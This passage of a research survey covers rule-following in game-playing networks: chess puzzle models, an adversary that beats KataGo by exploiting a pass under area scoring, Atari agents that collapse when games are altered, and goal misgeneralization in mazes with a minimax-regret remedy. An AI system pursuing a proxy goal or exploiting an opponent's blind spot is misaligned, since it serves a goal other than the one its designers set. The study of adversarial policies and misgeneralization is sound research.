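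On 300 puzzles with a forced checkmate in one to three moves, this version found a correct move in 84.6% of positions. ChessGPT, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on chess games, puzzles and websites, found one in 27.9%. KinGPT also scored higher than the 4-billion-parameter model C1-4B across 20 types of puzzle, 70.3% to 53.6%, though the two models were tested on different samples.

Another version of KinGPT was trained only on positions from Stockfish's games against itself. It solved 2.2% of the checkmate positions, and only 28.3% of its moves were legal. Tang sees this as evidence that the type of training position matters greatly. But this version trained on about 55,000 positions, compared with 13 million for the puzzle version, so the amount of data could explain much of the difference.

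ChessGPT's scores also depended on the test. Its developers reported that its accuracy on checkmate-in-one puzzles rose from 26.5% to 71.4% when the prompt included an evaluation of the position. Tang found that it rose only from 27.9% to 30.5% on his own puzzles, some of which were harder.

These are fairly weak players by current standards. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a language model to a strong chess network, and the combined system reached an estimated rating of 2697, close to that of a typical grandmaster on Lichess. They rated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071. All three ratings are for ordinary chess, so they aren't evidence against Tang's objection.

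KinGPT shows that a model can do well on puzzles without being able to do much else, but other models with good scores may work differently. The objection fits the strategy results of Mészáros and colleagues' network better than its legality results. Puzzles with an extra queen still contain many familiar tactics, and the network did almost as well on them as on ordinary puzzles. With 15 knights on the board, similar positions from training would be little help, and the network's choices almost never matched Stockfish's. Yet about 90% of its moves in the knight and rook positions were legal, far more than guessing among 1,968 possible moves would produce.

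## KataGo: a Go program that is told its rules, and the pass that still lost games

KataGo, an open-source Go program, receives both the position and the rules as input, whereas Mészáros and colleagues' chess network received only the position. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo's policy-value network, which learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does, but under rules that vary from game to game. Wu notes that almost all the major copies of AlphaZero for Go worked with only one board size and one set of rules.

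KataGo's evaluations seem to follow the rules it is given, at least in most positions. But in 2022, researchers found that its network could lose nearly every game when it played without search. It passed in positions it rated as almost certain wins, under rules it had trained on.

### Rules as inputs

In Go, two players take turns placing a stone on a point of a grid or passing. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying the last empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board wins. White gets some extra points, called komi, to compensate for moving second.

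The details of Go's rules differ between countries and organisations. Ko rules stop players from repeating positions forever, but they differ on what counts as a repetition. Some rule sets also allow suicide, a move that removes the player's own stones.

| Rule | What the network receives | What it alters |
|---|---|---|
| Board size | A grid that marks which points are on the board | Board |
| Ko | Two numbers for the type of ko rule | Dynamics |
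| Suicide | 1 if players may do it, otherwise 0 | Dynamics |
| Komi | The number of points, divided by 15 | Winning condition |

The network receives the stones as a stack of grids, like the channels in the Hex study, and the ko, suicide and komi settings as a short list of numbers. A small layer turns that list into one number per channel and adds it to the channel at every point of the board, so later layers can respond to the rules.

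In the 2019 training run, the program randomized the rules, komi and board size for each game. It chose between two ko rules with equal probability, and was equally likely to allow or forbid suicide. Komi was usually within a point or two of 7, but 5% of games used a much wider range. At first 37.5% of games were on the standard 19×19 board, and later half were. The rest were on boards from 9×9 to 18×18, and later runs included boards as small as 7×7. The network handles all these sizes with global pooling, as the Hex networks did, and also scales some of the pooled averages by the width of the board.

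Wu later changed how the program sets komi, as he explains under the name lightvector in Elom0's forum thread *AI Training*. The program first uses the network to estimate the fair komi for the board and rules, then shifts it at random. A small share of games get a very unfair komi. This exposes the network to how results change as komi moves away from the fair value.

### Rules added in later runs

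The first version used only area scoring, which counts a player's stones and the empty points they surround. Japanese rules use territory scoring, which counts surrounded empty points and captured stones. An unnecessary move inside one's own territory lowers the player's score by one under territory scoring but doesn't change it under area scoring, which counts the point whether or not it is empty.

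KataGo added Japanese rules during its third major run, from December 2019 to June 2020, according to KataGo's training history (2024). The KataGo v1.3 release notes also list stone-counting rules and many other combinations. KataGo's rule settings further include a tax on some empty points, a half-point "button" for the first player to pass, and bonus points for White in handicap games.

Japanese rules are hard to program because they rely on the players agreeing which stones are dead, meaning their owner could not save them from capture. KataGo's published rules (2021) handle this by adding two cleanup phases after both players pass, in which the players can capture dead stones without losing points for the extra moves.

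Wu corrected these rules around the start of 2021 because they gave the wrong result in some positions with two kos. According to the published rules, networks trained before the correction may still misjudge such positions, even in the new version of the program. These networks presumably learned the old meaning of "Japanese-like", and nothing in their input indicates that the meaning has changed.

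### Evidence that the evaluations follow the rules

KataGo has separate opening books of analysed small-board positions for area scoring and for Japanese-like rules. KataGo's *7x7 Highlights and Discoveries* (2021) puts Black ahead by 9 points before komi under area scoring and by 8 under Japanese-like rules, with best play on a 7×7 board. *9x9 Highlights and Discoveries* puts Black's leads on a 9×9 board at 7 and 6 points, respectively. The difference usually arises because Black makes the last move, and that stone is worth a point only under area scoring.

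The best move can change as well. In one 7×7 endgame, Black can connect two groups at once or first make a probing move inside White's corner. The book gives Black these margins before komi:

| Black's move | Area scoring | Japanese-like rules |
|---|---|---|
| Probe first | 7 | 6 |
| Connect at once | 5 | 6 |

If Black connects at once, White can put off two defensive moves until the players have filled all the neutral points. This gives White an extra neutral point, which matters only under area scoring.

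In another 7×7 position, the result depends on a seki, a standoff in which neither player can safely move first, so both groups survive. Area scoring counts the empty points a group surrounds in a seki, but Japanese rules don't. One of Black's best moves under Japanese-like rules loses the game under area scoring if komi is fair.

The books are better evidence about KataGo with a lot of search than about its network alone. KataGo misjudged the seki line in live analysis, and the deeper analysis for the book corrected it. The release notes for version 1.3 also warn that KataGo may misjudge some sekis.

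Play on 9×9 boards provides further evidence, though it has been analysed less. Some versions of KataGo tend not to open in the centre when komi is low enough to put Black ahead, but tend to open there when komi is high enough to put Black behind. This may be because the centre opening leads to complicated games, which suit a player who is behind.

Board size can change the correct evaluation far more than the scoring method does. *AI opinions on "fairest" komi by board size*, a post by Wu (lightvector), lists the probable results of perfect play on boards smaller than those KataGo trained on. Under Chinese rules, which use area scoring, Black wins by 25 points on 5×5, taking the whole board, but by only 4 on 6×6. A program that reused its 5×5 evaluation on 6×6 would be badly wrong. Yet after training on boards up to 19×19, KataGo plays at a high level on boards in the 20s and 30s, according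 to its notes on methods.

### Two ways to count the same board

Tromp-Taylor rules are a short version of the rules of Go that lets a computer score a game without judging which stones are dead. The game ends after two passes in a row. Course notes from the University of Alberta define a player's score as the number of points of her colour plus "the number of empty points that reach only her color". An empty point reaches a colour if a path of empty points connects it to a stone of that colour.

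People usually stop playing earlier, agree which stones are dead, remove them and count what is left. The mathematics education site NRICH notes that players with any experience take it for granted that dead stones are worth nothing.

In this made-up 5×5 position, X is Black, O is White, and it is White's turn. There is no komi.

```
    a b c d e
5   . X O . .
4   . X O . .
3   . X O . X
2   . X O . .
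1   . X O . .
```

The black stone on e3 is dead because White can capture it if play continues. Human players would remove it and give White columns c, d and e, so White would win 15 points to 10.

Now suppose White passes and Black passes too. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, the stone on e3 stays on the board. The nine empty points around it reach both colours, so they count for neither player. White has only the five stones in column c. Black has five stones in column b, five empty points in column a, and the stone on e3.

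| How the game ends | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| The players agree that e3 is dead | 10 | 15 |
| Both pass with e3 still on the board | 11 | 5 |
| White captures e3, then both pass | 10 | 15 |

White's pass turns a five-point win into a six-point loss. White could have captured the stone without losing points, since area scoring doesn't penalize moves inside one's own area. As lightvector explains in *Good territory scoring rules for training computers?*, this also makes area scoring suitable for self-play. The players can capture every dead stone without changing the result, so a computer can score the final board automatically.

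The one exception in KataGo's version of these rules is that players don't have to capture dead stones in territory surrounded by pass-alive groups. A group is pass-alive when the opponent could not capture it even if its owner always passed.

White's wall in the diagram is not pass-alive. If White kept passing, Black could capture it by filling every point to its right. Suppose White also had stones on all of column d and on e2, with the black stone on e4 instead of e3. White would then surround two separate spaces, and Black could never fill both. KataGo's rules would remove the black stone, and White would get all 15 points even after passing.

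### The pass that lost

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary, a program built solely to beat KataGo. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's strongest network at the time, when that network played without search. At that setting, the network is about as strong as a top-100 European player.

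The games ended much like the small example. KataGo controlled most of the board, but the adversary still had stones there that KataGo could easily have captured. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the adversary won under the scoring rules.

A small amount of search made a large difference. Each visit of the search evaluates one position, or uses the game's result if the game is over. The adversary also searches, which requires a model of how KataGo will reply. The weaker model assumes that KataGo plays without search, while the stronger one runs KataGo's own search.

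| KataGo's search | Adversary's model of KataGo | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | Weaker | 99.9% |
| 8 visits | Weaker | 15% |
| 8 visits | Stronger | 88% |
| 16 visits | Stronger | 8% |
| 32 visits or more | Either | 0% |

The search works here for the same reason as on the map with the closed door, because it continues past a wrongly valued position to a correct result. Suppose the network gives KataGo's pass a value of 0.99, where 1 is a certain win and 0 a certain loss. If the next visit tries a pass by the opponent, the game ends and the rules score it as 0, so the average for KataGo's pass drops to about 0.5. Later visits return to the opponent's pass because it is the best reply, and after four visits in total the average is about 0.25. Almost any other move now looks better. With very few visits, though, the search may never try the opponent's pass, especially if the network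 gives it a low probability.

In a sample of 250 games that KataGo played without search, it passed and lost in 247 and won the three in which it didn't pass. After its last move, its value head put its chance of winning above 99.5% in every game. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by about 86. The network's input includes which of the last five moves were passes, so it had the information it needed.

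The adversary's own value head predicted an average winning chance of 98.6%, close to the actual rate of 98.8%. A neural network can therefore learn to evaluate these positions if it trains on enough of them.

### The dispute about the rules

Many readers of the first version of the study objected that the adversary had won on a technicality. Under the rules people use, KataGo was far ahead, and no human opponent could have claimed the game by passing. Some critics argued that KataGo had trained under different rules, since Wu's 2019 paper says that players need not capture stones inside pass-alive territory. Others suspected that KataGo passed early because its developers had designed it to suit human opponents.

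Wang and colleagues replied that they had used one of KataGo's own training rule sets, with the same exception for pass-alive territory, and that the network received these rules as input. They had switched off KataGo's options for passing in a more human-like way. Wu estimated that this rule set made up "a few %" of the training data, or as much as 10 to 20% including rule sets that differ only in details such as ko and suicide.

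One of the researchers added that KataGo would not have won the published example games under any area-scoring rules it had ever supported. Its groups around the disputed territory were not pass-alive, so the exception did not apply. At least one critic checked the definition and withdrew the objection.

This counters the claim that KataGo was playing under unfamiliar rules. But the restriction to area scoring matters, because under KataGo's Japanese-like rules, two passes would have led to the cleanup phases, where it could still have captured the stones. The network had therefore trained under some rules that make such a pass safe and others that make it a blunder. It may not have learned to use the scoring input to tell them apart in these positions. A researcher could test this by giving the network the same position under both scoring rules and comparing the probabilities it assigns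 to passing.

The scoring rule alone also doesn't explain why different networks failed against different opponents. By the end of training, the adversary beat KataGo's newest network almost every time but won only about 22% of its games against an older one. Without search, that older network lost every game to a program that made random legal moves. When Wang and colleagues stopped the network from passing early, it no longer lost to that program.

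In a further reply in the online discussion, a commenter accepted that the rules were the same but questioned whether the network could have learned that passing loses in these positions, since they might be very rare in self-play. The commenter didn't see this as much of a flaw, because KataGo normally searches and a short search finds the problem. Training the network to spot such positions might also make it slightly worse at ordinary Go.

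### A familiar rule in an unfamiliar position

The researchers and this last critic agree on most of the facts but disagree, largely, about what it means to have trained on a rule. KataGo's newest network had learned from about 57 million self-play games. If even 2% of them used the disputed rules, that is more than a million games. But the network learns how a rule affects a certain kind of position only from games where such a position comes up, and a rule can be in force for a whole game without deciding the result.

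One of the researchers pointed out that KataGo's network should learn whatever its search discovers, because it is trained to imitate that search. This holds only for positions that the search examines during training. Wang and colleagues suspect that their adversary produces games very different from those in self-play. Two strong copies of KataGo are unlikely to reach a position where one side is far ahead but has left much of its territory unsecured.

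Two features of the 2019 training method probably made such positions rarer still. First, the network learned only from recent games. By the end of that run, it was training on about the latest 22 million of 241 million recorded positions. Games played by the weak early networks may have left many dead stones on the board, but those games would have dropped out of the training data.

The second is that the program recorded fewer positions once a game looked decided. If the search gave the losing side less than a 5% chance for five turns in a row, the probability of keeping a position for training fell to

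0.1 + 0.9 · p / 0.05

where p is the losing side's estimated chance. With p at 0.5%, the program kept only 19% of positions. This saves effort on games that are really over, but it also removes most of the positions in which a confident evaluation might be wrong. If later runs kept this setting, it would have applied to positions like those in the adversary's games.

Training also does little to correct a rare mistake. The penalty for KataGo's value head is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result, times a constant. If it gave a 0.5% probability to a loss that then happened, the penalty is about 5.3 before the constant is applied, which is large for one position. But if only one position in a million is like this, the mistake adds just 0.0000053 to the average. The later section on mazes covers a theory of what agents learn when the decisive situations are rare.

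KataGo stops making the losing pass when it has enough search to find that the pass loses. So the goal of the program as a whole is to win under the rules in force, not by the human count, and it makes the pass because its evaluation is wrong. This contradicts some readers' view that the pass counted in KataGo's favour because human opponents would want it to stop there.

Wang and colleagues also tried to remove the problem without retraining the network. They programmed KataGo not to pass until its only remaining legal moves were inside its own pass-alive territory. The adversary then lost every game, which confirms that it had been winning through the passes. (A new adversary trained against this version found a different weakness, which does not depend on the scoring rules.)

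The ban on passing caused a new mistake in sekis, where a player who has to move can lose a whole group. In one position with a seki in the corner, ordinary KataGo with 128 visits passes and wins by 8.5 points. The version with the ban has to play in the seki, which lets its opponent capture the stones there and win by 25.5 points.

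## Altered Atari games: agents that fail when the task is made easier

Finding KataGo's losing pass took a specially trained adversary, but agents that play Atari games can fail after much simpler changes. Some score nothing when an experimenter removes the enemies, even though people find the game easier without them.

Researchers usually run these games in the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of games for the Atari 2600 console. The agent controls the joystick and receives any change in score as its reward. Its standard input is the last four frames of the screen, each shrunk to 84 by 84 greyscale pixels. The agents in this section each learn a single game and act without looking ahead, so they can't use search to correct evaluations that a rule change has made outdated.

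### Changing a game through its memory

Atari games are closed programs, so an experimenter can't edit the rules directly. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2024) overwrites the console's memory while the game runs. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and setting them to 0 turns every car black. Other cells control how the cars move, and setting these to the same value makes the cars drive in line.

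Some changes take more work. Pong stores the position of the opponent's paddle in two memory cells, but only changing cell 21 moves the paddle, because the game overwrites cell 50 on the next step. To create a "lazy" opponent, HackAtari compares the ball's position from one step to the next to find its direction. While the ball is heading for the agent, HackAtari holds the opponent's paddle where it last touched the ball.

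HackAtari began with 50 variations on 16 games and now has more than 224 on more than 33 games. Some only recolour objects without changing the rules. Others change the dynamics, for example by removing a danger, and a few change the reward.

The easier versions are the most informative tests because a player who understood the task should do at least as well on them as on the original game. A lower score on a harder version may only reflect the added difficulty.

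### Scores on the altered games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse and Blüml, 2025) compares six algorithms. Four of them (DQN, C51, M-DQN and i-DQN) learn the value of each action, while PPO and IMPALA learn a policy and a value estimate. The agents trained only on the original games, then played 32 variations of 17 games. Each score is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results, from 30 episodes for each of three training runs. Performance changes are measured from the agent's score on the original game.

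The researchers also recruited 160 people, each of whom played one game in its original form and then in one altered form. The table gives some of the results for PPO, these players, and random play.

| Game and change | PPO, original | PPO, altered | People, original | People, altered | Random, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: lazy opponent | 18 | −15 | −15.2 | −12.2 | −20.6 |
| Freeway: cars stand still | 31 | 7.6 | 17.7 | 35.8 | 0.5 |
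| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 | 0 | 460 | 2,431 | 0 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 1,836 | 0 | 2,626 | 12,192 | 0 |
| Boxing: player is red | 99 | −1 | −2.8 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball are red | 391 | 4 | 8.4 | 10.3 | 1.0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 | 357 | 997 | 674 | 202 |

People's average score rose in 13 of the 15 variations they played, while PPO's fell in 14. People did slightly worse in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze and in a version of Bank Heist with two police cars, so these two may not be simplifications. The agents' scores still fell far more in Bank Heist, where PPO went from 1,062 to 0 and people went from 269 to 242.

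The human comparison is better evidence of whether scores rise or fall when a game is altered than of who plays better. PPO scored far higher than these players in the original Pong, and their scores were close with the lazy opponent. People also always played the altered version last, after at least 25 minutes of practice on the original. Practice could explain their three-point gain in Pong, but probably not their fivefold gain in Kangaroo.

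Some agents did better on some of the easier games. In a version of StarGunner with motionless flying enemies, DQN's score rose from about 59,000 to 235,000 and IMPALA's from 167,000 to 878,000, while PPO's fell from 29,000 to 4,000. Raw scores can also rise just because points are easier to earn. This probably happened in one version of Asterix, where C51's score rose more than tenfold, but the score of random play in the human study also rose about ninefold, from 219 to 2,063.

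### A cue that stops working

In ordinary Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. Some of the same researchers had found earlier that agents learn to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. When the experimenters hid the opponent or stopped it from moving after its shot, the agents could no longer catch the ball.

If the lazy opponent returns the ball near the top of the screen, it stays there while the ball travels diagonally towards the bottom. An agent that follows the opponent then waits at the wrong height. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the image that affect an agent's decision, don't reveal this problem. Delfosse and colleagues point out that the maps highlight both paddles and the ball, so an observer could easily conclude that the agent has understood the game.

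A scale that Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, use for their own tests makes it easier to compare the algorithms:

ϱ = (r_altered − r_min) / (r_original − r_min)

Here r is the return and r_min is the lowest possible return, which is −21 in Pong. PPO therefore retains (−15 + 21) / (18 + 21), or about 15% of its performance. DQN also retains 15%, i-DQN about 8% and C51 about 31%. IMPALA's return, however, fell only from 9 to 6, so it retains 90%. Not every agent trained on the original game relies on the shortcut.

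Two similar versions of Freeway give quite different results. When the cars stand still on the road, PPO scores 7.6 and M-DQN 0.4. When the cars stop at the edge, presumably out of the way, the scores are 39 and 40, higher than in the original game. Both agents still cross the road, so they don't seem to have the wrong goal. They may have learned to wait for a nearby car to pass, which never happens if the car has stopped. But this doesn't explain IMPALA's scores, which are 35 when the cars stop on the road and 11 when they stop at the edge.

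### When the easy points disappear

In Kangaroo, the player climbs from floor to floor to rescue a young kangaroo while monkeys attack. An agent can earn more by punching monkeys than by completing the rescue. When the monkeys and coconuts are removed, the climb is safe, but an agent trained with PPO scores nothing because it learned to earn points from the monkeys and did not learn to earn the points that remain.

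PPO also fails in Seaquest, where it scores 0 without enemies to shoot, while people score more than four times as much as before. People presumably score by rescuing divers, although Delfosse and colleagues describe the original game as rewarding only the shooting of enemies. If that were so, nobody could have scored in this version. *GRAIL*, a 2026 study of agents that combine neural networks with logical rules, similarly reports that ordinary neural agents tend to keep firing at enemies for minor points instead of pursuing the main objective.

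The agent was rewarded for punching and shooting, so when it collects those points it is doing what it was trained to do, even if the game's designers had something else in mind. It may fail after the change because it never found the other source of reward, rather than because it learned the wrong goal.

The 2024 experiments support this explanation, because they also trained PPO on the altered games from the start:

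| Game and change | Original game | Altered game, trained on original | Altered game, trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: lazy opponent | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Boxing: one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

In the first three games, PPO can learn the altered version about as well as the original, so its failure there comes from what it learned in the original. Delfosse and colleagues think the Ms. Pac-Man agents remember a route instead of learning to navigate. In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, PPO scored 0 even when it trained on the altered game. It never found the reward, so an agent without earlier training on the original would do no better. People who had played only the original scored 12,200 in the altered Kangaroo and 50,000 in the altered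 Donkey Kong, perhaps because a person can guess that the top of the screen is worth reaching.

### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

If pixels encourage shortcuts, describing the objects on the screen to the agent might help. Delfosse and Blüml tested several such inputs, all with PPO. Binary masks mark where objects are but not what they look like. Planes put each type of object on a separate grid. A semantic vector lists the objects' properties as numbers. ScoBots are agents that make decisions using human-readable concepts, such as the distance between two objects.

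Each cell gives the score on the original game and then on the altered one.

| Game and change | Pixels | Binary masks | Planes | Semantic vector | ScoBots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: player is red | 99 → −1 | 96 → 96 | 97 → 96 | 87 → 87 | 51 → 51 |
| Pong: lazy opponent | 18 → −15 | 19 → 12 | 19 → 17 | 19 → −20 | 16 → 17 |
| Freeway: cars stand still | 31 → 7 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 19 | 31 → 0 | 30 → 41 |
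| Amidar: enemies become pigs | 1,052 → 1,313 | 525 → 513 | 527 → 108 | 357 → 25 | 116 → 18 |
| Bank Heist: two police cars | 1,062 → 0 | 1,192 → 0 | 1,154 → 0 | 1,163 → 61 | 720 → 108 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 732 → 0 | 2,013 → 0 | 293 → 0 | 293 → 0 |

Object inputs solve the problem with colours, because a list of positions is the same whether the boxer is white or red, but they don't reliably remove the other shortcuts. The semantic-vector agent receives the ball's position directly and still does worse than the pixel agent against the lazy opponent. ScoBots handle Pong and Freeway but score nothing in Seaquest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) finds that masks reduce the drop in performance from visual changes but leave agents vulnerable to changes in the game's logic.

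Object-based inputs can also introduce a weakness that pixel inputs don't have. When pigs replaced the usual enemies in Amidar, the pixel agent did slightly better, but the planes, semantic-vector and ScoBots agents did much worse. This is probably because their inputs depend on an object's type, so a pig no longer counts as the enemy the agent learned to avoid. Binary masks don't record the type, and the agent that used them was hardly affected.

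How positions are represented also matters. Derstroff and colleagues replaced screen coordinates with each object's position relative to the player, then tested the agents on a selection of HackAtari variations and, separately, on screens with the whole image shifted slightly.

| Agent | Loss on HackAtari variations | Loss when the picture shifts |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with pixels | 7% | 88% |
| Simple network, screen coordinates | 62% | 44% |
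| Simple network, relative coordinates | 7% | 5% |
| Transformer, screen coordinates | 30% | 50% |
| Transformer, relative coordinates | 4% | about 1% |

Relative coordinates don't change when everything moves together, so the near-zero losses in the last column follow from the design. The 7% loss for pixels is more surprising, given the collapses in the 2025 study. It depends partly on which variations the researchers chose and how they summarised the results. An interquartile mean across games leaves out the lowest quarter, so complete failures in a few games may not affect it. These figures therefore don't measure how brittle Atari agents are in general.

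Logical rules can help agents find reward during training. *GRAIL* reports that an ordinary PPO agent scores an average of 1,045 on a simplified version of Kangaroo. Its own agents use logical rules whose concepts are defined with help from a language model. They score about 3,600, close to the 3,683 of a similar agent that uses definitions written by experts. But these agents trained on the simplified games, so their scores don't show what happens when a game changes after training.

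### Which changes could reveal a wrong goal

Delfosse and colleagues call the Pong agents misaligned and use "goal misgeneralization" to mean shortcut learning in reinforcement learning. Langosco and colleagues define the term more narrowly, requiring that the agent still capably pursue some goal. Many of the failures on altered Atari games don't clearly meet that condition.

Shifting or recolouring the picture doesn't change the dynamics or the reward, so if the score collapses, the most likely cause is that the network no longer recognises the objects on the screen. In River Raid, an extreme case, a change of colours cut PPO's score from 16,186 to 368, well below the 1,476 of random play. PPO agents with binary masks scored about the same in both versions. Some colour changes are harmless, though. In Breakout, PPO did fine when all the blocks were red but failed when the paddle and ball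 were red.

The lazy opponent in Pong is a better test for shortcuts because every object looks the same as before and only the relation between the opponent and the ball changes. But a low score doesn't show whether the agent has a wrong goal. If its paddle stays level with the opponent's, the agent is competently doing the wrong thing, though it is debatable whether to call that a goal or a bad way of predicting the ball. If the paddle moves erratically, the agent has lost its skill. Recording the paddle's position would distinguish these cases.

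An agent's failure after enemies are removed has several possible explanations, because the change takes away a source of reward and a familiar part of the image, and leaves a task the agent may never have learned. A clearer test in Kangaroo would keep the monkeys and start the agent one step from the young kangaroo. An agent that walked back down to punch monkeys would be showing a preference, though that preference might be correct given how the game awards points. The maze experiments in the next section avoid this difficulty by rewarding only one thing.

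HackAtari can change only what a game keeps in memory, so it is poorly suited to some of these tests. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch so that researchers can edit the rules directly. PPO agents trained on 15 of these games again performed worse on most modifications, including simplifications and changes that only swapped objects' images. In Kangaroo and Bank Heist, the agents found the same shortcuts as in the original games.

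The new version of Kangaroo also lets researchers move the ladders, which HackAtari can't do. If an agent that used to climb well now jumps where a ladder used to be, it has memorised a route. Other modifications penalise punching or turn bonuses into penalties. An agent that keeps collecting the former bonuses is like the Hex network that kept connecting its sides in Misère Hex, because in both cases the experimenter changed the reward after training. Delfosse and colleagues recommend reporting changes to appearance, dynamics and reward separately, since some modifications change the objective or the best policy, which makes a lower score ambiguous.

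## Mazes where the agent learns the wrong goal, and training that prevents it

Mazes avoid much of the ambiguity of the altered Atari games, because an experimenter can reward the agent for reaching an object, such as a piece of cheese, and then move the object. If the agent takes an efficient route to where the cheese used to be, it can still navigate the maze but is pursuing something other than the cheese.

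Experiments like these showed that goal misgeneralization is a distinct failure. A later theory explains when ordinary training allows it and suggests a way to choose training levels that rules it out.

### Coins, cheese, keys and shields

Langosco and colleagues used games with randomly generated levels, so that an agent can't succeed by memorising a few routes. In the platform game CoinRun, when they placed the coin at random instead of at the right-hand end, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end. It still picked up the coin more often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

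They then ran three tests in mazes. In the first, the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and the agent kept going to that corner after the cheese moved. In the second, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the designer wanted, since nothing in training showed whether the shape or the colour mattered.

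The third maze had keys and chests. The agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

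Shah and colleagues showed that an agent can create the new situation itself. In one gridworld, an apple earns 1 point, a monster's attack takes away 1 point, and a shield destroys the monster that runs into it. The agent trained on 25-step episodes, where monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples, although a shield had never earned it any reward. Another agent became so good at chopping trees that it wiped out the forest its reward depended on, and then took a long time to learn to leave some trees standing.

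Gopher, a language model, showed a similar failure without any reinforcement learning. Its prompt contained ten examples in which the model had to ask for the values of two unknowns before doing a sum. It then handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly, but when a sum had none, it still asked a question first, such as "What's 6?"

More varied training helped in several of these cases. An agent trained on 100-step episodes encountered situations without monsters and went back to collecting apples. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. But when Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position only within a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

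Most of these experiments were designed to produce the failure, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, so they provide little evidence of how common it is.

### Levels that distinguish two goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) first sorts levels by whether they can reveal a proxy goal. Let V(π, θ) be the expected return of policy π in level θ under the true goal, and let V*(θ) be the highest return possible there. Let Ṽ(π, θ) be the return under the proxy goal.

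A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that maximises Ṽ also maximises V. If the cheese is in the corner, for example, the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese. Training in such a level doesn't favour one goal over the other.

A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that maximises Ṽ loses more than C under the true goal:

V(π, θ) < V*(θ) − C

If the cheese is outside the corner, an agent can go straight to the corner and stay there, which is optimal under the proxy goal but earns no reward under the true one. Another agent with the proxy goal could visit the corner and then fetch the cheese, so the definition requires only that some policy that is optimal under the proxy goal does badly under the true one. If walls seal off the cheese, the level is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese is, because no policy can earn any reward under the true goal.

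Goal misgeneralization becomes a risk when distinguishing levels are rare in training but common afterwards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues write α for the proportion of distinguishing levels in training and β for the proportion afterwards.

### Why a few distinguishing levels may not be enough

Training rarely finds the best possible policy, so the theory assumes only that it finds one whose average return is within some small amount ε of the best. The first theorem applies to returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that satisfies

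V(π, Train) ≥ V*(Train) − ε

but pursues the proxy goal perfectly after training and has

V(π, Deploy) < V*(Deploy) − βC

Here "Train" and "Deploy" stand for averages over the levels used in training and those met later.

Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels, and training stops once the average return is within 0.02 of optimal. For simplicity, assume the agent can always reach the cheese and earns 1 for doing so. A policy that always goes to the corner and stays there earns 1 in 99% of levels and 0 in the rest, so its average return is 0.99, above the 0.98 at which training stops. If the cheese is never in the corner after training, the same policy earns 0.

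The proof works the same way. A policy that always follows the proxy goal loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in distinguishing ones, so its average loss is at most α. The same arithmetic could apply to rules that rarely decide a game, like the scoring rule behind KataGo's losing pass.

The theorem shows that such a policy can pass, but not that training will find it. Another policy with the same average might go to the cheese in every maze but lose a little time on each route. The agent's network and training method, which the theorem doesn't model, determine which policy it learns. Perfect training would exclude the corner policy if α is above 0, but not if α is 0.

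### Choosing levels by regret

Regret is how far an agent's return falls short of the best return possible in the same level:

G(π, θ) = V*(θ) − V(π, θ)

The corner policy has a regret of 0 when the cheese is in the corner and 1 when it is elsewhere. Its average regret over a fixed set of training levels is 0.01. If an adversary, a program that picks levels to maximize regret, chooses the levels instead, they will all have the cheese outside the corner, and the average will rise to 1.

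The training objective is then to find the policy whose regret is lowest when the adversary has done its worst, which is called minimax expected regret. In the second theorem, a policy comes within ε of the lowest achievable value of that worst-case regret. The theorem states that its return after training must satisfy

V(π, Deploy) ≥ V*(Deploy) − ε

whatever the shares α and β are. The proof assumes that the agent can see which level it is in. One policy can then play optimally in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in every level, including the rarest. In the example, 0.02 would be the most it could lose anywhere, and the corner policy loses 1.

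The adversary needs no information about the proxy goal, because any policy that neglects the true goal will have high regret on at least one level. If the adversary is imperfect but always comes within η of the highest regret, the guarantee only weakens from ε to ε + η. Conversely, any policy within ε of optimal on every possible mix of levels is also within ε of minimax expected regret.

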